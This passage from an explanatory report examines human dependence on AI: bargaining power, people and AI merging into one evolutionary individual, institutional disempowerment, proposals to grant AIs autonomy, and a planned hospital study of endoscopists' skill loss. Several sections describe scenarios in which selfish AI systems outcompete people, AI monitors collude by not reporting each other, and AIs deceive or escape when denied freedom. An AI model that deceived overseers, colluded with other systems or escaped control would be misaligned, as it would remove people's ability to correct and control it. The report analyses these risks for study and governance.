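People may not get a good bargain even when one is possible. If the AI has most of the bargaining power, people get only what they would have if cooperation broke down, or whatever the AI must pay to keep them working. The translator with a single AI supplier is in the same position.

People can also gain leverage by being able to do damage. If the AI would lose 20% of its output without people, and they could destroy a further 10%, it has reason to give them as much as 30%. But if its output grows tenfold and people can do no more damage, the share they can destroy falls to 1%, and the total falls to 21%, which is less than they need. An AI that gives up output to avoid damage would also be better off if people didn't exist, so the relationship is no longer mutualism.

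Mohseni's conclusion depends on AI becoming more independent as it becomes more capable. This is plausible if AI and robots can eventually do all human work, including making chips, but new tasks for people could keep appearing. Growth would also delay the point at which people and AI can no longer bargain. If AI made resources ten times as productive, people would need only 10% of them, and a bargain would remain possible until the AI was 90% independent. A fully independent AI that doesn't care about people would gain nothing by sharing with them. People would still be no worse off than before AI if it could get everything it wanted without taking what they have.

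Biology has examples of partners that lasted only while they were useful. Mohseni mentions a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's work. Most horses and mules in the United States likewise disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the same reasoning applies to the people who control it, and the outcome for everyone else depends on how much those people care about them.

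### One individual made of people and AI

Mutual dependence might instead become so deep that neither side could leave. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) raises the possibility that people and AI could merge in this way. A similar merger produced the cells of animals and plants, which descend from two microbes that once lived separately. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

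However strongly a person and an AI were coupled, they would form a new evolutionary individual only if the combination itself could reproduce, vary and pass on its traits. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a simple way this could happen, in which each child receives an AI whose algorithms come from the parents' AI systems. Selection could then act on the pair if some combinations of person and AI left more descendants than others.

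In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey compares this with two other routes. In the first, AI systems that reproduce on their own could form lasting partnerships with people, as the ancestors of the nucleus and the mitochondrion did with each other. In the second, AI could remain shared infrastructure that changes which people have the most children. Today's language models fit the second route, which would not by itself create a new individual because no combination of person and AI reproduces.

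Inheritance from parent to child would take many human generations to have much effect. Rainey also describes a route through companies, which could be faster. If a translation agency's methods, records and training were all stored in an AI, someone could copy that AI to start a new agency much like the old one. Competition might then favour agencies whose staff follow the AI's routines closely, and those agencies would hire and keep people who do.

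Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and no present combination of people and AI meets all its conditions. It is still useful for showing that the side that starts a merger need not end up in charge. People could become like mitochondria, essential but controlled by something else. According to a press release on Rainey and Hochberg's paper, carried by the German news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, many such transitions reduced autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That stability benefits the whole, but not necessarily its parts. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that an evolutionary individual would not necessarily have a single mind, so people inside it might still think separately and object to their position.

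### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because neither can function without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy what they want mainly because employers need their work. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate people and extend their rights.

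If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People could keep all their votes, and any group of voters that could decide an outcome before still could, but they would have less labor and taxes to withhold if the government ignored them. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics.

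The decline might be hard to see in ordinary statistics. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers' position was secure. They also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while losing influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford food, land or energy.

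The argument assumes that need is a major reason why institutions treat people well. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Governments have enslaved and killed people whose labour they needed, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. Many states also pay pensions to people who no longer work. But pensioners can vote, and workers expect to become pensioners, so pensions don't show how a state would treat a whole population it had no use for.

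*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that technology will keep advancing. If progress stopped while people still did much of the work, they would keep some of their leverage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a partly sympathetic review, accepts that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete.

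### Trade, property and moral claims

Matthew Barnett questions whether losing relative power would be bad. In a comment under Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he compares people to European aristocrats, who lost influence in the industrial revolution without necessarily becoming worse off as individuals. People with nothing to sell but their labour would be in trouble, but people also own land, businesses and shares. Barnett argues that they could live on these, as retired people do, provided the law protected their property.

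This can work even if AI systems own more and more of the economy. Suppose people start with 90% of all capital and AI systems with 10%. People's capital grows by 5% a year and the AI systems' by 10%, and nobody spends any of it. After 100 years, people would be about 130 times richer but would own only 8% of the total. They could buy far more of any goods whose supply can grow. But if the price of land rose in line with total wealth, they could afford less than a tenth as much land as at the start.

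Barnett's reply therefore depends on whether AI systems compete with people for scarce resources, and on whether the law continues to protect people's property. Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people or escape. Mohseni replies that rights to trade keep the peace only while an AI gains more from trade than from breaking the rules, and that it gains nothing from trade once it no longer needs people. Laws could still protect people after that, but only if they were enforced, either by an AI that cares about people or by something built into the AI itself.

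*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) also challenges the assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. AI systems may have interests that deserve moral weight, and Barnett thinks a flourishing AI civilisation could be worth pursuing even if people had relatively little power. People who agree on who would hold power could still disagree about who should hold it, so measuring dependence can't settle that disagreement.

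### Mutualism with rules

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, argues that people and AI can keep benefiting each other if institutions set limits on AI and keep its actions reversible. His simulation tracks human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict, and combines them into a coexistence index on which higher values mean better outcomes.

| Governance | Coexistence | Conflict |
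|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.374 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.207 |

Chakraborty also tried 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. People and AI came to coexist in 52.5% of them, AI came to dominate in 40.5%, and both sides got stuck with little benefit in 7.0%. The outcome depended mainly on how developed AI was at the start, which suggests governance works best if it begins early.

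These results are weak evidence that governance will work. The equations include governance as a force that reduces conflict and steadies the system, so it was almost certain to help. The index also counts strong governance as part of good coexistence, so removing it automatically lowers the score. The simulation shows that moderate governance can produce a stable partnership if governance works as Chakraborty assumes, and he describes the simulation as a test of the model's consistency.

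Mohseni's model gives a more specific condition for how strong governance has to be. The average penalty for selfish AI systems must exceed what they gain by being selfish. Suppose helpful systems leave 20% of their resources to people, selfish ones leave nothing, and systems spread in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 30% of their resources, the average penalty is 15%. That is less than the extra 20% that selfish systems keep, so they still spread. If the monitors take 60%, the average penalty is 30%, and selfish systems no longer have an advantage.

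If there are too many AI systems for people to check, the systems may have to monitor one another. If selfish systems don't report each other, they become harder to detect as they spread. In this example, the selfish systems would die out if they started below a third of the population and take over if they started above it. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, and making binding agreements while people can still halt the development of more independent AI. A later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

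## Measuring dependence in one workplace: a worked example

Suppose the endoscopy department of a large hospital buys an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies and recommends whether to remove them. The department's managers want to know how dependent their doctors will be on the system after a year. The department and its results are invented, but the figures used to plan the study come from real research.

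The department has 40 endoscopists at four clinics, and each endoscopist performs about 40 suitable colonoscopies every three months. The managers want to be able to detect a drop as large as the one in the Polish colonoscopy study.

### The timetable

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| Months 1 to 3 | Nobody has the AI. All doctors take a test on recorded colonoscopies. |
| Months 4 to 7 | One clinic a month, in random order, starts using the AI. |
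| The next 12 months at each clinic | Doctors use the AI for three weeks out of four and work without it in the fourth. |
| The following four weeks | Nobody at the clinic uses the AI. Doctors take new tests on the first day and at the end. |

The department has to collect the baseline before the AI arrives, because nobody can reconstruct it later. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) gives the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position that hospitals should monitor detection before, during and after introducing AI.

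Staggering the start dates helps separate the effect of the AI from that of the season. If detection falls at each clinic soon after its own start date, a winter backlog is an unlikely cause. A trial in 29 UK hospitals uses staggered start dates, chosen at random, according to TrialX's *nationwide study of artificial intelligence in adenoma detection for colonoscopy*. *A Nationwide study of Artificial Intelligence in Adenoma Detection* (Olabintan, Marynina and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first eight hospitals to finish. Detection rose with the AI and returned to its starting level when the hospitals switched it off, so these early results show no lasting harm or learning.

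The AI-free weeks show how well doctors work alone while they are still used to having the AI, which is what the Polish study measured. The last four weeks show how well they work after the AI has been removed, as in the Norwegian trial. Mori and colleagues suggest that such a break may be needed to test doctors' own ability fairly. The managers should schedule the AI-free weeks in advance, as the Polish centres did with their AI-free days. These weeks also give doctors regular practice, so doctors in a department that used the AI every day might lose more skill than those in this one.

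Once all four clinics have the AI, the department can no longer compare them with each other, so it also needs a similar hospital without AI, because detection rates can change without it. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that 55% of doctors at US veterans' hospitals who started with detection rates below 40% reached that level after their hospital got AI, but so did 20% of such doctors at hospitals without it. The improvement at hospitals without AI is probably regression to the mean, which can also pull down high rates, as it may have done in Poland.

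### How many procedures the study needs

The managers want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula for comparing two rates, p1 and p2, is:

procedures per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With the two Polish rates, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820 procedures in each period.

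This assumes that every procedure is independent. In fact, two colonoscopies by the same doctor tend to have more similar results than two by different doctors. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, and is 0 if procedures by the same doctor are no more alike than any others. *Improvement of participation rate in colorectal cancer (CRC) screening*, a trial protocol, gives typical values of 0.001 to 0.05 and a formula for the correction:

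inflation factor = 1 + (procedures per doctor − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 40 procedures per doctor and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 39 × 0.02, or 1.78. The study therefore needs about 1,460 procedures per period, or 37 doctors with 40 each. The department's 40 doctors provide 1,600, so three can drop out. The study would need about 2,420 procedures per period if the correlation were 0.05, the top of the range that *Stent Omission after Ureteroscopy and Lithotripsy (SOUL)* also uses to plan a trial of kidney-stone surgery.

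A smaller department can't easily make up for having fewer doctors by measuring more procedures from each, because each further procedure by the same doctor adds less information. With 20 doctors, it would need about 220 procedures from each. With 16 or fewer, no number of procedures would be enough.

The correction is designed for trials that compare different doctors. This study follows the same doctors throughout, so stable differences between them cancel out, and fewer procedures may be enough unless the AI affects some doctors much more than others. But the comparison hospital adds uncertainty. Showing that detection fell by 6 points more than it did there would take about 3,000 procedures per hospital in each period. Fan recommends simulating the whole study beforehand, including dropouts and measurement errors, instead of relying on a formula.

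The same calculation weakens one reassuring result. Pedersen and colleagues originally planned 688 procedures per phase for each of their two groups of Norwegian doctors, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. By the formula, each group needed about 1,370 per phase. With 688, either group alone would have had little more than an even chance of showing such a change.

### Doctors who won't work without the AI

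Some doctors may refuse the AI-free weeks, as some of METR's programmers refused to work without AI. The department can reduce this problem by asking for consent before the AI arrives, when nobody is used to it yet. The booking system should assign patients, so that doctors can't withhold the cases they would find hardest. Anyone who still refuses should face no penalty, a condition Fan sets for studies of students, and should take only the tests on recorded cases.

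Suppose four of the 40 doctors refuse, and detection among the other 36 falls from 28% to 26%. The department's average would be 26.2% if the four would have stayed at 28%, and 24.4% if they would have fallen to 10%. Reporting both averages is more honest than reporting 26% and leaving the four out.

A doctor may also switch the AI on during an AI-free week because she is worried about a patient. The main analysis should still count that examination as AI-free, since dropping it would remove the cases in which she felt she needed help. *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy* likewise analyses patients in the group to which the trial assigned them. Counting these examinations as AI-free can hide part of a loss of skill, so the department should also report how often doctors switched the AI on.

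### Protecting patients

Doctors working without the AI may miss growths it would have caught. In the US veterans' hospitals, the detection rate rose by 4.2 percentage points where doctors had AI and fell by 0.7 points elsewhere, a difference of 4.9. At that rate, doctors would find an adenoma in about 78 fewer patients over the department's 1,600 AI-free examinations. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial, the difference was 12.5 points, which would mean 200 fewer patients. But the experienced doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' study gained nothing from AI, and Mori and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies that found no benefit in everyday practice. The number of patients affected might therefore also be close to zero.

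Not all of these misses would matter equally. Many small adenomas never become dangerous, and the veterans' hospitals with AI did not find significantly more cancers than the others. The department could also hold AI-free sessions for patients whom AI doesn't seem to help. These include people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*, but results from them might not apply to other patients.

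Another safeguard is to leave the AI running on a screen that only a colleague can see. If the doctor passes a spot the AI has marked, the colleague records the miss and asks her to go back. This limits the risk to the patient, although the doctor may search less carefully knowing someone will catch her mistakes. The department should also agree on a minimum detection rate and stop the AI-free weeks if the rate falls below it.

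Testing doctors on recorded colonoscopies avoids the risk to patients. Doctors watch the videos and press a key whenever they see a growth, first alone and then with the AI's marks. The researchers can plant wrong marks or remove correct ones, which would be unethical with real patients. The results are also more precise because every doctor sees the same growths. If each test contains 50 growths and doctors' changes in score have a standard deviation of 10 points, 40 doctors at each hospital are enough to detect a difference of about 6 points between the hospitals' average changes. Each test should use new videos of similar difficulty, so that doctors can't remember the answers.

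A video test doesn't measure how well a doctor steers the camera or exposes the bowel wall, and people try harder when they know someone is testing them. Before replacing AI-free sessions with videos, the department should check whether doctors who do well on the test also find more adenomas in the clinic. With an intraclass correlation of 0.02, even a perfect test would have a correlation of only about 0.67 with clinic results, because 40 examinations give a noisy measure of one doctor's detection rate.

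### A profile instead of a score

The next table shows results for two invented hospitals, Hilltop and Riverside, after a year of AI use. Each score is the percentage of growths that doctors spotted in recorded cases.

| Measure | Hilltop | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the AI | 70 | 85 |
| Score with the AI | 90 | 90 |
| Score without the AI after a year | 70 | 70 |
| Withdrawal loss | 20 | 20 |
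| Part due to the AI's original benefit | 20 | 5 |
| Part due to lower unaided ability | 0 | 15 |
| Followed the AI when it was right and they were wrong | 90% | 90% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong and they were right | 10% | 60% |
| Difficult treatment choices that doctor and patient made themselves | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Time to regain the earlier score without the AI | None needed | 10 weeks |

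The treatment choices involve values as well as facts. For example, removing a tiny growth from a frail 88-year-old might cause bleeding without benefiting her, because she might not have lived long enough for it to become cancer. Researchers could review 20 such cases and check whether the doctor discussed priorities with the patient before looking at the AI's recommendation.

An index based on withdrawal loss would give both hospitals 20 points. But if the supplier withdrew the product, Hilltop's patients would get the same care as before the AI, while Riverside's would get worse care for ten weeks. Riverside's doctors are also much less likely to notice if the AI starts making mistakes. Averaging all the rows into one score wouldn't solve the problem, because the score would depend on each row's weight, and a quick recovery could cancel out accepting wrong advice without question.

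The profile doesn't explain why Riverside's score fell, so the managers should read it alongside the results from a comparison hospital.

### How much dependence is tolerable

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it any more. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later, they can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Robert Wachter, a physician quoted by Rosenbluth in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, makes a similar point about doctors who would struggle to examine a heart without a stethoscope. In the same article, the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replies that AI is different because it can get worse as the world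 around it changes, so people have to keep supervising it.

Whether a skill is still needed therefore depends on how often the AI fails and what happens then. A hospital can estimate this as follows:

extra misses per year = failures per year × weeks each lasts × patients with a growth per week × extra share missed

Suppose each hospital sees 30 patients a week with one growth each. Once every two years, the AI is down for two weeks. Once every ten years, a faulty update makes it overlook a quarter of the growths that doctors would otherwise have found, and nobody notices for 26 weeks. If doctors follow the AI's mistakes at the rates in the profile, Hilltop misses a further 2.5% of growths during those 26 weeks and Riverside a further 15%.

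| Extra misses in an average year | Hilltop | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| From outages | 6 | 6 |
| From faulty updates | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 8 | 18 |

If the hospitals' boards decide to tolerate 10 extra misses a year, Hilltop is within the limit and Riverside is not. Riverside could meet the limit by training its doctors until they follow the AI's mistakes no more than about 20% of the time. Or it could check the AI's performance often enough to catch a faulty update within eight weeks, which would reduce the total to just under 10. A backup system would shorten outages, but it wouldn't help with a faulty update if it ran the same software.

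Exceeding the limit isn't necessarily a reason to give up the AI. With the AI, Riverside finds 78 more growths a year than before, which is 5% of its 1,560. Subtracting the 18 extra misses leaves it about 60 ahead. The limit shows that Riverside could get more of the benefit with less risk.

These figures are only as accurate as the guesses about failure. Outages are easy to count, but a hospital may never have had a faulty update, so it should repeat the calculation with higher and lower estimates. A simple count of misses is also unsuitable where many failures at once would be much worse than the same number spread out. An intensive-care unit that can manage one patient without its AI may be unable to manage ten, so it should tolerate less dependence than the average suggests.

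### When people are rewarded for the measure

Suppose Hilltop's managers promise a bonus to any clinic that cuts its withdrawal loss from 20 points to 10. The doctors could earn it by ignoring some of the AI's correct marks, which would lower their score with AI from 90 to 80. Their unaided score would still be 70, and patients would be worse off. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people have a reason to change the number itself.

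Other measures have similar weaknesses. Doctors can do badly on purpose in the baseline test to make any later change look better. They can avoid following wrong advice by rejecting all advice, which is why the profile also shows how often they accept correct advice. Even a detection rate can depend on judgement. In the Norwegian trial, doctors judged for themselves whether a polyp reached the 5-millimetre minimum by comparing it with an instrument. If a bonus depended on the rate, a doctor might record a 4-millimetre polyp as 5 millimetres.

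The simplest protection is not to attach rewards or punishments to the results. Fan proposes that in studies of students, researchers, not the teachers who grade them, control the data, and that nobody use the results for high-stakes decisions about individuals. In a hospital, this would mean managers see results for the department but not for each doctor.

Results for individual doctors would often mislead the managers anyway. A doctor whose true detection rate is 28% will usually score between 14% and 42% over 40 examinations. In the Norwegian trial, six doctors' rates fell between the first and last phases, five rose and two were unchanged. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5% and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. Chance could account for much of these changes.

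Keeping the results completely secret would also be wrong, because a doctor might do so badly that patients are in danger. Before the study starts, the department should decide what score would trigger a second test and who outside management would see the result.
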